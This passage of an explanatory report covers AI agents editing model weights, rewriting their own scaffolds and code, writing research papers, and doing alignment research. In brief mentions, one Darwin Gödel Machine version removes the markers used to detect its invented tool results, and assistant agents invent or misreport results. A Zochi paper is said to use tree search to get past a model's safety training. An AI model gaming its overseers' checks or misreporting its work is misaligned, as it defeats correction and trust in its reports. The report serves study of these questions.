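The product $uu^{\top}W$ is the part of $W$ that writes along $u$. Subtracting it once would erase that part, but subtracting it six times leaves $-5$ times the original, so the signal reverses and becomes five times as strong. Astra changed 64 columns of 1,024 numbers in each of the two layers, or $2 \times 64 \times 1{,}024 = 131{,}072$ weights, about 0.016% of the model.

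After the edit, the MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the score rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. According to Inc. Russia, the successful session took about 20.3 hours.

### What the edit repaired

A starting score of 7.9% gives a poor idea of how much mathematics the small model knew. For answers that finish, the score splits into two parts:

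$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of answers that finish} \times \text{share of finished answers that are right}$$

If only 7% of answers finish, accuracy can't go much above 7%, even if the model could solve more of the problems. In Syed's rerun of the edited model, 67.8% of answers finished and 76.8% of those were right, for an overall accuracy of 52.1%.

Syed also tested the unedited model with its reasoning mode switched off, so that it answered directly, and it scored 41.0%. A user could therefore have got most of the improvement by changing one setting. The edit beat that setting by about 7 points by MIT's figure or 11 by Syed's. These numbers are rough because the protocols differ, but they are a better guide to what Astra added than the headline gain of 40 points.

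Other researchers soon tried different edits on the same model. Hu, Tang and colleagues at Shanghai's AI laboratory repeated the search with Astra in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), and Kundu used Claude Opus 5.5 in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026). The studies count answers slightly differently, so gaps of a few points between their results mean little.

| Change to Qwen3.5-0.8B | Who found it | MATH-500 score |
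| --- | --- | --- |
| None, reasoning on | | 7.9% |
| None, reasoning off | | 41.0% |
| 131,072 weights in layers 15 and 19 | GPT-6 Astra, in the MIT study | 48.1% |
| 1,023 weights in layer 23 | GPT-6 Astra, in the study by Hu and colleagues | 37.8% |
| Scale of the final normalisation and scores of two tokens | Claude Opus 5.5, in Kundu's study | 58.1% |
| 1,398 weights | Gradient training by Syed | 45.7% |
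| Astra's edit plus 139,750 trained weights at half strength | Syed | 62.2% |

Claude's edit shows how little of the gain may depend on understanding the network. It changed the output stage, where the model turns a score $z_i$ for each possible next token into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Scaling the final normalisation has the same effect as raising the temperature, an ordinary setting that any user can change. A higher temperature makes the model's choices more random, which helps it escape a loop. Kundu found that scaling alone raised the score from 6.7% to between 20.9% and 22.1%, about a third of the gain. Claude also adjusted the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning. Kundu's ten experiments cost a total of $83.38 in API calls.

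Syed's gradient training provides a comparison that the MIT study lacks. He collected correct answers that the small model had given with reasoning off, rewrote them in the format of its reasoning mode, and trained only the weights with the largest gradients. Changing 140 weights raised the score from 15.4% to 39.0% with a budget of 4,096 tokens. The training runs took between 2 and 9 minutes on one GPU, and 50 examples were enough. Astra's edit scored about 19% at that budget because the model still reasoned at great length. It overtook the trained edits only at a budget somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tokens.

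The tiny share of changed weights is also less remarkable than it sounds. When Syed trained 1,398 weights in random positions, the score barely moved. When he trained 139,750 random ones, about as many as Astra edited, it rose to 43.4%. So an edit of Astra's size is large enough to fix this fault without a precise choice of weights. Still, Astra's edit and Syed's trained one do different things, and combining them scores at least 10 points higher than using either alone. Syed thinks Astra's edit may have improved how the model reasons, while his own made it stop in time.

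### Models with less to repair

The gains shrink when a model has no obvious fault. Hu and colleagues also had Astra edit Qwen3.5-9B, which already scored 97.70% on MATH-500. The best candidate gained 29.69 points on a practice set but lost 0.35 points on the held-out problems, and Astra kept the original weights. Astra also kept the original weights in five of the other 15 editing runs, which together with this one covered two models and seven kinds of test. The larger model gained a little on other tests, such as 3.03 points on scientific problems.

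Both the MIT group and Kundu also tried Gemma 3 270M, a tiny Google model that seldom loops. Neither could improve its mathematics.

Even where there is a fault, the search doesn't always find a good repair. Three of Hu and colleagues' runs to improve the small model's mathematics changed the same layer but gained 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. The run that gained the most changed 1,023 weights, and the one that gained the least changed more than a million.

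Writing a whole network from scratch is a better test of whether a language model can put new abilities into weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), from the Alan Turing Institute, confirmed that Astra can write small networks that play simple video games. Its Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307 points, compared with the 517 reported by the MIT group. Two language models then translated one of these networks, in which only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero, back into Python code. The code chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested, so Astra had worked out a strategy as a program and encoded it in the weights.

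There is no such simple program for recognising handwritten digits. Astra's networks averaged 49.6% accuracy on that task, against 96.7% for a trained network of the same design and 82.0% for a method that compares each image with the average picture of each digit. The networks are also tiny. One study cited in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) found that Astra could read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) claims that an agent can also write new capabilities into language models. If that holds up, editing could add capabilities as well as repair existing ones.

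### A model that edits itself

In the MIT study, a frontier model edited a much smaller one. In the preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, led from the University of Illinois, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B edit the weights of a copy of itself, which they call self-rewriting. Earlier systems such as SEAL had a model write its own training data, but gradient updates then changed the weights.

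The model starts a session with a report on its failures on practice problems. In each turn it can run Python code on its weights, read its hidden states, or test an edit. It can use up to 20 forward passes and 200 code runs, and the software blocks gradients and optimisers. The software also blocks changes to the output layer and the last normalisation, which would rule out Claude's temperature trick. In a test, the original and the edited model answer the same problems with the same random seeds, so differences between them are less likely to come from luck.

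In one session the model found that 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens, while 96% of the finished ones were right. It computed the direction separating its hidden states for finished and unfinished answers and tried to weaken it in late layers, which made results worse. It then removed 5% of that direction from the two output matrices of layer 8. This edit improved results in all three of the model's tests. On 490 unseen problems, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

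The researchers then added a check on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit an edit. In the eight sessions they report with this check, the model submitted three edits and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another raised it by 4.0 points. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), produced by an automated newsroom, the third produced a statistically insignificant gain of 0.5 points.

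The model achieved the 6.6-point gain by raising one setting, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer. It then finished more of its answers. The setting helps control how fast the memory in these layers fades. This change is tuning, although developers normally leave the setting to training.

Recursive self-improvement would require gains to build on one another. These did not, because all eight sessions started from the original weights and the original model did all the editing. Fan and colleagues stress that accuracy never fell over the sessions, but three unrelated edits would appear in order of increasing accuracy by chance one time in six.

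They also claim that the ability emerges as models get larger. The 2-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 made no edit. The 4-billion version added random noise, which cut its score to zero in its own tests, and then withdrew the edit. The 9-billion version submitted a damaging edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to 0. But the self-improvement comparison isn't quite even, because the largest model's successful sessions used a smaller token budget, which made tests quicker. At the budget that all four sizes shared, the largest model also withdrew its edit.

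The evidence from the repair task is more mixed. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with strong noise, and the copy then answered nothing correctly. They told the model only that some values were corrupted. It found a weight 1,397 times the typical size in its matrix, limited such outliers there and in 19 other matrices, and raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. None of the smaller versions repaired their copies. Limiting outliers only in the matrix where it found that weight would have restored accuracy to 55.0%, so the other 19 changes did harm. Looking for outliers is a standard debugging step, but the model chose it without help.

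The Rio Times found no independent replication by 26 November, but the preprint had appeared only ten days earlier, so this doesn't yet count against it. Still, the 6.6-point gain comes from one team's runs with one family of models, mostly on mathematics. The MIT result has stronger support because Syed re-evaluated the published weights and Kundu got a similar gain with another model. Syed's gradient baseline covers only the small model, so it doesn't show how ordinary training of a few weights would compare at 27 billion parameters.

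### Who supplied the idea

Human researchers had the idea of editing weights by hand before AI agents did it. In 2022 researchers located facts inside a language model's weights and changed them, and in 2024 others removed a behaviour by deleting a single direction, much as Astra and Qwen did. The MIT group had the idea of giving the job to a general-purpose language model, and named a model that edits itself as future work. Fan and colleagues gave Qwen a ready-made function that weakens a chosen direction, and Qwen used it for its edit in layer 8.

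The models made the diagnosis and chose the layer, direction and strength. That is real research work, and Astra did it in a network that people had not already debugged. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, described it as Astra being good at old-school mechanistic interpretability (the study of what the parts of a network do), not as anything spooky. On the five-level scale, the edits range from tuning to recombination. If weight-space programming turns out to be a new method, people deserve the credit for proposing it.

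Directly editing weights is also unproven as a way to improve frontier models. Goworek and colleagues point out that running a frontier model as an editor may cost more than training a small network from scratch.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Some agents improve themselves without changing any weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. Each version reads records of tasks it failed, then proposes and makes a change to its own Python code. Versions that still work, including some with middling scores, enter an archive of possible parents for later versions.

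The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on a selection of tasks from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software. The agent gave itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. Human developers of coding agents had already used similar techniques, so the changes are engineering and recombination. When asked to stop inventing the results of tools it had not run, one version cheated by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect this.

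Here the improved agent does make the next improvement, which Qwen's edited copies never did. But it improves only its scaffold. The agent used a commercial language model over the internet and had no access to the weights, and training a replacement would have cost far more than editing Python code. People also set the archive, the method of picking parents and the test, and these stayed fixed.

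Weco's AIDE² likewise rewrites its own scaffold while the model stays the same. Its predecessor, AIDE, writes machine-learning code by exploring a tree of candidate programs. Better scaffold code can help the same model use more of its existing knowledge, as fixing repetition did for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

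## Research papers written by agents

Research papers have no score like the ones agents use to measure each change when they write kernels, redesign layers or edit weights. The author of a paper has to find evidence that could settle a question, notice when the evidence is too weak, and convince other researchers that the answer matters. Two teams have tested whether agents can manage a whole research project. Sakana AI, the company behind the AI CUDA Engineer, submitted AI-written papers to a workshop for blind review. A team based at Princeton gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the human authors to grade the results.

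### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

Sakana AI announced its AI Scientist in autumn 2024, promising a new era in scientific discovery at about $15 per paper. According to the independent assessment *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), the system's most positive reviewers had not tested it and relied on the company's own information.

Sakana AI's system has had two main versions. The company gave the first a starting program, such as a simple training run for a small language model, and the system proposed variations on it. The later version writes its own starting program, and it produced the workshop papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the system's work in four stages.

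A person first names a subfield of machine learning, and a language model builds an archive of research directions, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and an experimental plan. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and drops any idea that looks too similar to existing work.

The system then writes a program for its experiments, runs it and builds a tree of variants, repairing those that crash and extending those that look promising. It starts with a working prototype, tunes it, runs the main experiments, and then removes or changes parts to see which matter. Each run can last at most an hour, so the AI Scientist, like autoresearch, can test only ideas that show their value in a short run.

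In the writing stage, the system fills in a conference template section by section and runs up to 20 rounds of searches for papers to cite. The Automated Reviewer then scores the paper using the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The later version typically takes from several hours to more than 15 to produce a paper.

Lu and colleagues use the Automated Reviewer's scores to argue that the papers improve with newer models and more computing power, so its accuracy matters. They report that it predicts conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do, with a balanced accuracy of 66% for papers from 2025. This measure is an average of two rates:

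$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\text{FPR}) + (1-\text{FNR})\big]$$

The Automated Reviewer has a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.52, meaning that it would accept about half of the papers the conference rejected. Its false negative rate (FNR), the share of accepted papers it would reject, is 0.17. Human reviewers had the reverse rates, an FPR of 0.17 and an FNR of 0.52, in a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. Balanced accuracy is therefore 0.655 for both. The comparison is rough because, as Lu and colleagues note, the two sets of papers come from different conferences. Still, a reviewer that accepts so many rejected papers is a poor tool for deciding whether weak papers have become good ones.

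### One acceptance out of three

With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three papers to I Can't Believe It's Not Better, an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limits of deep learning, including ideas that did not work. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, which was above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said that in all likelihood they would have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as it had planned. The other two papers fell short of acceptance. *The AI Scientist-v2*, by Yamada, Lange and colleagues, describes the withdrawn paper as the first entirely AI-generated workshop paper to pass peer review.

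The successful paper reported a negative result, the kind this workshop looks for, and the system's writing prompts included instructions for the workshop's format. Negative results are useful because they help other researchers avoid approaches that don't work. But this paper offers no new technique, so it can't count as a new method on the five-level scale, however original its hypothesis was.

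People also chose which papers to send. The researchers picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, and checked whether the idea fitted the workshop, whether the code ran and implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was correct. They did not edit the papers. Lu and colleagues argue that this selection only saved money, because without it the system would have produced the same three papers along with others. That is a fair defence of the claim that AI wrote the papers, but it doesn't show how good the system is on its own, because picking promising ideas is part of research and people did it here.

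The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. If the three papers had been typical submissions, each with a 70% chance, the probability of at least one acceptance would have been

$$1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973$$

and the probability of two or three would have been 78%. One acceptance is therefore a little worse than three typical submissions would usually manage, though with so few papers the difference could easily be chance. The team's own reviewers concluded that one paper met the standard of a workshop and that none met the standard of the main conference.

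Lu and colleagues list naive or underdeveloped ideas among the system's common faults, along with faulty implementations and inaccurate citations. They also write that it isn't clear how far AI systems can produce creative ideas like those behind great conceptual leaps in science. Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers on the project, is more hopeful about its successors. In UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), he imagines communities of AI agents that build on their own earlier discoveries. The workshop experiment didn't test this.

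### Can the system tell whether an idea is new?

The AI Scientist relies on its novelty check to avoid repeating old work. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the checks from both versions of The AI Scientist and from five other systems. A language model rewrote each of 95 recent papers as four research proposals, each more heavily disguised than the last, for 380 copies in total. A good check should reject a copy if the original is among the earlier papers it consults, and should usually accept it if the original is missing.

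The researchers also collected 400 machine-generated ideas whose contributions were missing from earlier related papers but later appeared, at least in part, in papers by humans. A good check should accept these ideas. The table includes CoI-Agent, a rival system for generating ideas, and ClaimNov, a check the researchers built.

| Novelty check | Copies rejected, original in the list | Copies rejected, original missing | Later-published ideas rejected |
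| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Scientist, first version | 380 of 380 | 91 of 380 | 52% |
| AI Scientist, later version | 362 of 380 | 117 of 380 | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 of 380 | 31 of 380 | 4% |
| ClaimNov | 367 of 380 | 18 of 380 | 1.5% |

The first AI Scientist's check caught every copy, but it would have rejected about half of the ideas that researchers later published. All the checks in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, so an outdated model can't explain the errors. The later version's check gives no final verdict, so the researchers had to add one, which makes its figures less certain.

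The checks did even worse with ideas that were partly new. Liu, Zhao and colleagues took 100 of the later-published ideas and added one contribution from an existing paper to each. The first AI Scientist's check accepted 18 of them, and the later version's check accepted 29. Most good research combines new ideas with old ones, and a check this strict might well have rejected the transformer. ClaimNov accepted 91 because it separately compares each claim in a proposal with earlier work.

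Others need to confirm ClaimNov's lead, because its developers designed the test and found that CoI-Agent did about as well on whole proposals once they accounted for related examples. The test also relied on a language model to determine which ideas were later published. But CoI-Agent's result suggests that the AI Scientist's high rejection rate comes from the design of its check, and that a better check could be built.

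### Old ideas in new words

In that audit, the original paper was in a list of about 20, but an agent in normal use has to find it among millions. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, measured how much harder this is, using 480 deliberate copies of published papers. When given the original, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognised about 89% of the copies. When they had to search Semantic Scholar for it, as the AI Scientist does, they recognised 51% and 69% respectively. The commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin caught none of the 36 copies submitted to it. A novelty check can therefore reject new ideas that sound familiar, and accept old ones because its search misses the source.

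In Gupta and Pruthi's main study, thirteen experts examined 50 documents that language models had written as original research, including ten showcase papers from the first AI Scientist. The experts actively searched for sources and scored each document's similarity to earlier work from 1, for a completely original proposal, to 5, for a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the suspected sources to confirm every score of 4 or 5.

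Twelve of the 50 documents (24%) had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. They included three of the ten AI Scientist papers, two of which scored 5. The share rises to 36% when it includes cases where the researchers couldn't reach the source's authors. Only two documents scored 1.

The machine-written proposal "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification" borrows its method from a 2023 paper. It describes a way to estimate how confident a language model is in its answers, and each step corresponds to a step in that paper. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how similar the answers are to one another, becomes a "resonance graph" in the proposal. The proposal came from a study in which experts rated machine-written proposals as more novel than human ones. The experts were asked to judge novelty and feasibility, but not to look for copying.

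A score of 4 means that a large part of the method combines two or three earlier works without crediting them. On the five-level scale, a new combination like this is recombination, as ASI-Arch's winning designs are, and the fault is the missing credit. A score of 5 means that the main method is not new.

The 24% figure has weaknesses. The experts were told to presume plagiarism, which may have raised their scores, and in four cases the source's authors lowered a score by two points or more. The study also had no human-written papers for comparison, so it can't show whether machines borrow more than people do. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may differ. Still, the finding weakens any claim of originality that rests on a reader's impression, even that of an expert reviewer who doesn't look for the source.

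### Giving agents an unpublished question

Blind review also involves a lot of chance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Because AI-written papers cost little to produce, a developer can also submit many and announce only the acceptances. Sakana's team reported all three of its submissions, but other developers may not report all of theirs.

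ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by Intology's system Zochi into its main proceedings, a higher standard than Sakana's system met. People helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the replies to reviewers. The paper uses tree search to find ways around a language model's safety training over several turns of conversation. Tree search is an old technique, so this looks more like a recombination of existing ideas than a new method.

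Another test, *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), hides the solutions of five prominent conference papers and tests whether agents can match them on each paper's own measures. In one run, an agent beat the solution from a spotlight paper at ICML 2025, a top conference, but the agents could not do this reliably. The test still gives agents a number to improve, which most research questions don't have.

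Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. The papers' lead authors then reviewed what the agents wrote as if for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their work. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the reviewers have spent months on the question.

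One question, which became known as the Personas project, was whether researchers can treat a language model's personality traits as directions in its weights, then measure, combine and control them. The other, the TabPFN project, concerned transformers that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical or financial records. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design a method to detect harmful changes in the data without knowing the right answers for the new data, using something specific to this kind of model.

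Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, money for GPUs, its own computer, and web access. It could start copies of itself as assistants and send drafts to several AI reviewers. The researchers wrote the questions without hinting at a solution. People stepped in three times: to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable version of each paper.

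### Good engineering, rejected papers

The agents did all the engineering themselves apart from that one bug. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and produced complete papers with code to reproduce the results. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing in the TabPFN project, the agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked a group of coauthors for predictions, and nine of the 11 who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

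Human reviewers rejected both papers. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the Personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
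| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The Personas paper scored highest on originality. Africa thought the method and approach seemed new, although they built mainly on earlier work. Training a model on harmful answers to a narrow set of questions can make it behave badly in general, and he was interested in the agent's finding that training it only on the style of such answers did not. He criticised the evidence most. The agent had chosen five traits, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", without a clear reason, and measured them partly by counting words typical of each trait. A model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words, so this measure could overstate how much control the method gives.

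Nguyen found less novelty. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal could. He called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The paper also recommended an alarm that doesn't depend on the type of model, which he judged to be either identical to a published method or part of another one. As in Gupta and Pruthi's study, a specialist was needed to spot the overlap.

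Both reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own early approaches, which is good evidence that the agents could come up with reasonable research ideas. The agents did worse than the researchers only later, when those ideas ran into problems.

### Five failure modes

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, their summary of the study for AI as Normal Technology, Kirgis and colleagues report spending more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs. They identified five recurring problems.

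The agents had poor judgment about what a publishable paper requires. The Personas agent set aside 42 hours to explore three methods. It got some basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents relied heavily on small, hand-written or artificial data sets, which made it hard to conclude anything from a failed test.

They also responded to setbacks without much creativity. The Personas agent set out to show that changing a trait would affect behaviour it hadn't trained, such as a tendency to cheat on tasks, but an early test found no effect. Africa later suggested that the agent's small training sets were largely to blame, because these behaviours are hard to produce even under good conditions. The agent gave up the positive claim and used more computing power to show that the negative result held for other models, where a researcher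 might have built a better data set or a stronger test. Africa, who followed its progress, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

The TabPFN agent showed the clearest failure to backtrack. It considered six approaches to the alarm and abandoned them all within the first 14 hours. It had about 110 hours left and could have given the problem to an assistant that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but it never tried a new approach. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that the required kind of alarm wasn't possible and revised it through ten rounds of AI review, each ending in a weak reject.

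The agents also managed their resources badly. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could check the balance at any time and had been told to use the money. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn how long work takes from human data, and so underestimate how much an agent can do in a few hours.

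Finally, the agents gradually stopped following instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS could have rejected them without review. Only one of the two agents used the credit it had for the best AI reviewing tool. During a project of several days, an agent has to compress its record of earlier work to stay within the model's limits, and some instructions seem to get lost.

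The agents' own reviewing assistant never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as Africa and Nguyen. But it listed the serious ones alongside many minor ones, and the agents tended to fix the minor ones, add caveats and scale back their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI judge of research could provide the missing score for training better agents. They can't tell whether their judge is reliable, though, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

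The logs contain no sign of the cheating that has affected kernel benchmarks. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data didn't support them. The main agent caught all five cases in which an assistant invented or misreported a result.

### Would another model do better?

The scaffold could have limited Opus 4.8's performance. The OpenClaw bug forced the TabPFN agent to restart its session 14 times and the Personas agent five times, and each restart erased some of the agent's working memory. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own scaffold, with the same time and money budgets. If the agent stopped early, the program gave it a new review and sent it back to work.

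GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. It made no new contribution, ran experiments too small to settle the question, and produced a draft with badly formatted figures. It did find a real data set in which conditions had changed, whereas the Opus agent had worked almost entirely with artificial changes. It had the opposite budget problem, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses. That left little money for the larger experiments and the writing, although nearly 100 hours remained.

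The team also tried to improve the scaffold. Earlier trial runs with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off had gone worse, and the researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to prevent the same failures. It made broad changes based on single examples, and none seemed to address the underlying problems.

Kirgis and colleagues could not use Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, as the research agent because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They also did not test GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the experiments.

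### How much two rejections can show

The sample is small, with two questions and only five runs, including the trial runs and the GPT-5.6 Sol check. Both questions called for an original, open-ended study. Agents might do better at more incremental research, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended work.

The reviewers may have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the evaluation. One sign of this is a side comment in Africa's review, which he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". An agent could miss that point and still answer the question well. However, the AI reviewers had no approach of their own to defend, and they made many of the same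 criticisms. Both scores were also so low that a modest bias probably wouldn't have changed the decisions.

The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its negative result. A human researcher could have abandoned the project or asked for more time. The original authors also spent much longer on their papers and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents left much of their time unused.

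The core team's members are also known for arguing that runaway recursive self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, and they say this could have affected their choice of questions and their reading of the logs. They tried to compensate by including coauthors with other views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had committed to a conclusion too early. Before the experiment, the coauthors' median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak accept, so the rejections surprised few of them. The team has released the reviews and the agents' logs and code for other researchers to check.

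One reader replied to AI as Normal Technology that the evaluation measures the model and the scaffold together. Planning, budgeting and deciding when to stop may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model, so an improvement in one could be mistaken for an improvement in the other. The reader asked for the scaffold's full instructions so that others could separate the two. The check with Codex partly answers this objection, since a different model in a different scaffold failed in much the same way. But the team put less effort into adapting that scaffold, and two-thirds of the surveyed coauthors had said in advance that a failure might be due to the scaffold.

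Kirgis and colleagues cite two other open-ended tests that ran into related problems. In an experiment by the AI Village, a project that lets several AI agents work on shared goals, agents trained a model but chose their data poorly. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but didn't improve.

The disagreement over what the rejections mean for AI progress depends on how much of AI research is open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues expect agents to speed up work with a clear measure of success, such as making models more efficient, but they don't expect this to cause explosive progress. Suppose that half of all research time goes into measurable work and agents make that half a hundred times faster. The overall speed-up is then

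$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/100} \approx 1.98$$

so research goes about twice as fast, and the open-ended half takes up almost all of the remaining time. If the open-ended share were only 5%, the same agents would make research almost 17 times faster. The share is unknown, and it could change if laboratories find ways to turn open-ended questions into measurable ones. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation regularly with more papers, newer models and better scaffolds.

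## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no score to improve, and human reviewers rejected their papers. In two studies in 2026, Anthropic instead gave agents alignment research problems with a clear score and compared their results with those of human researchers. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The agents got better scores than the human researchers in both studies.

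### A weak model teaches a strong one

The first study, from April 2026, is about weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can't test this directly yet, so they have a small model, standing in for the person, supervise a larger model, standing in for the advanced AI. Burns and colleagues introduced this experiment in 2023.

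The small model first trains on examples of a task with correct labels. It then labels new examples, with many mistakes, and the large model trains on those labels without access to the correct ones. The large model may already be able to do the task better than the small model, and the aim is to find a training method that brings out this ability instead of training it to copy the mistakes.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two open models from Alibaba, with 0.5 billion parameters for the teacher and 4 billion for the student. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the student's accuracy with two reference points:

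$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_\text{student} - a_\text{teacher}}{a_\text{ceiling} - a_\text{teacher}}$$

Here $a_\text{ceiling}$ is the large model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean a student accuracy of 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

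Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. They ran their own experiments, shared findings and code, and sent predictions to a server that returned the PGR. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

However, the two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could devise new ones and build on the researchers' code. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents also had about seven times as many hours. The 0.23 therefore shows how well four known methods do on this task, and two people trying to invent a better one might have scored higher.

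People also influenced where the agents looked by giving each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost triple the human score, or a little under 0.69. The variety that people supplied may explain much of the remaining gap to 0.97.

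### Old ingredients, new combinations

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. The last column rates them on the five-level scale.

| Method | What it does | PGR | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency probe with evolutionary search | Finds the student's own sense of which answer is better, then adjusts the student to be consistent and confident | 0.93 | Recombination |
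| Posterior labels | Estimates when the teacher is wrong and corrects its labels | 0.78 | Recombination |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representation | 0.75 | Recombination, with some modification |
| Confident examples first | Trains on the labels the teacher is surest of, then on all of them | 0.68 | Between tuning and recombination |
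| Learnability weighting | Trusts labels more on examples from which the student learns most | 0.62 | Recombination |

The best of these uses the fact that a good judge should prefer the same answer whichever one it reads first. Let $p$ be the probability the student gives to the first answer being better, and $p'$ the same probability after the two answers swap places. The agent's method rewards

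$$\big(1 - |p - (1 - p')|\big)\,|2p - 1|$$

averaged over many examples. A student that gives 0.9 and then 0.1 is consistent and scores 0.8. A student that gives 0.9 both times simply likes whatever comes first, and scores 0.16. The reward needs no correct labels, so the method can make small random changes to the student's parameters and move towards those that raise it. The probe, the consistency check and this kind of search all come from earlier human work. Joining them in this way may well be new.

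The second method applies Bayes' rule. For each example, it multiplies how likely the teacher's label would be under each possible answer by the student's own opinion:

$$P(y \mid \text{teacher's label}) \propto P(\text{teacher's label} \mid y)\; P_\text{student}(y)$$

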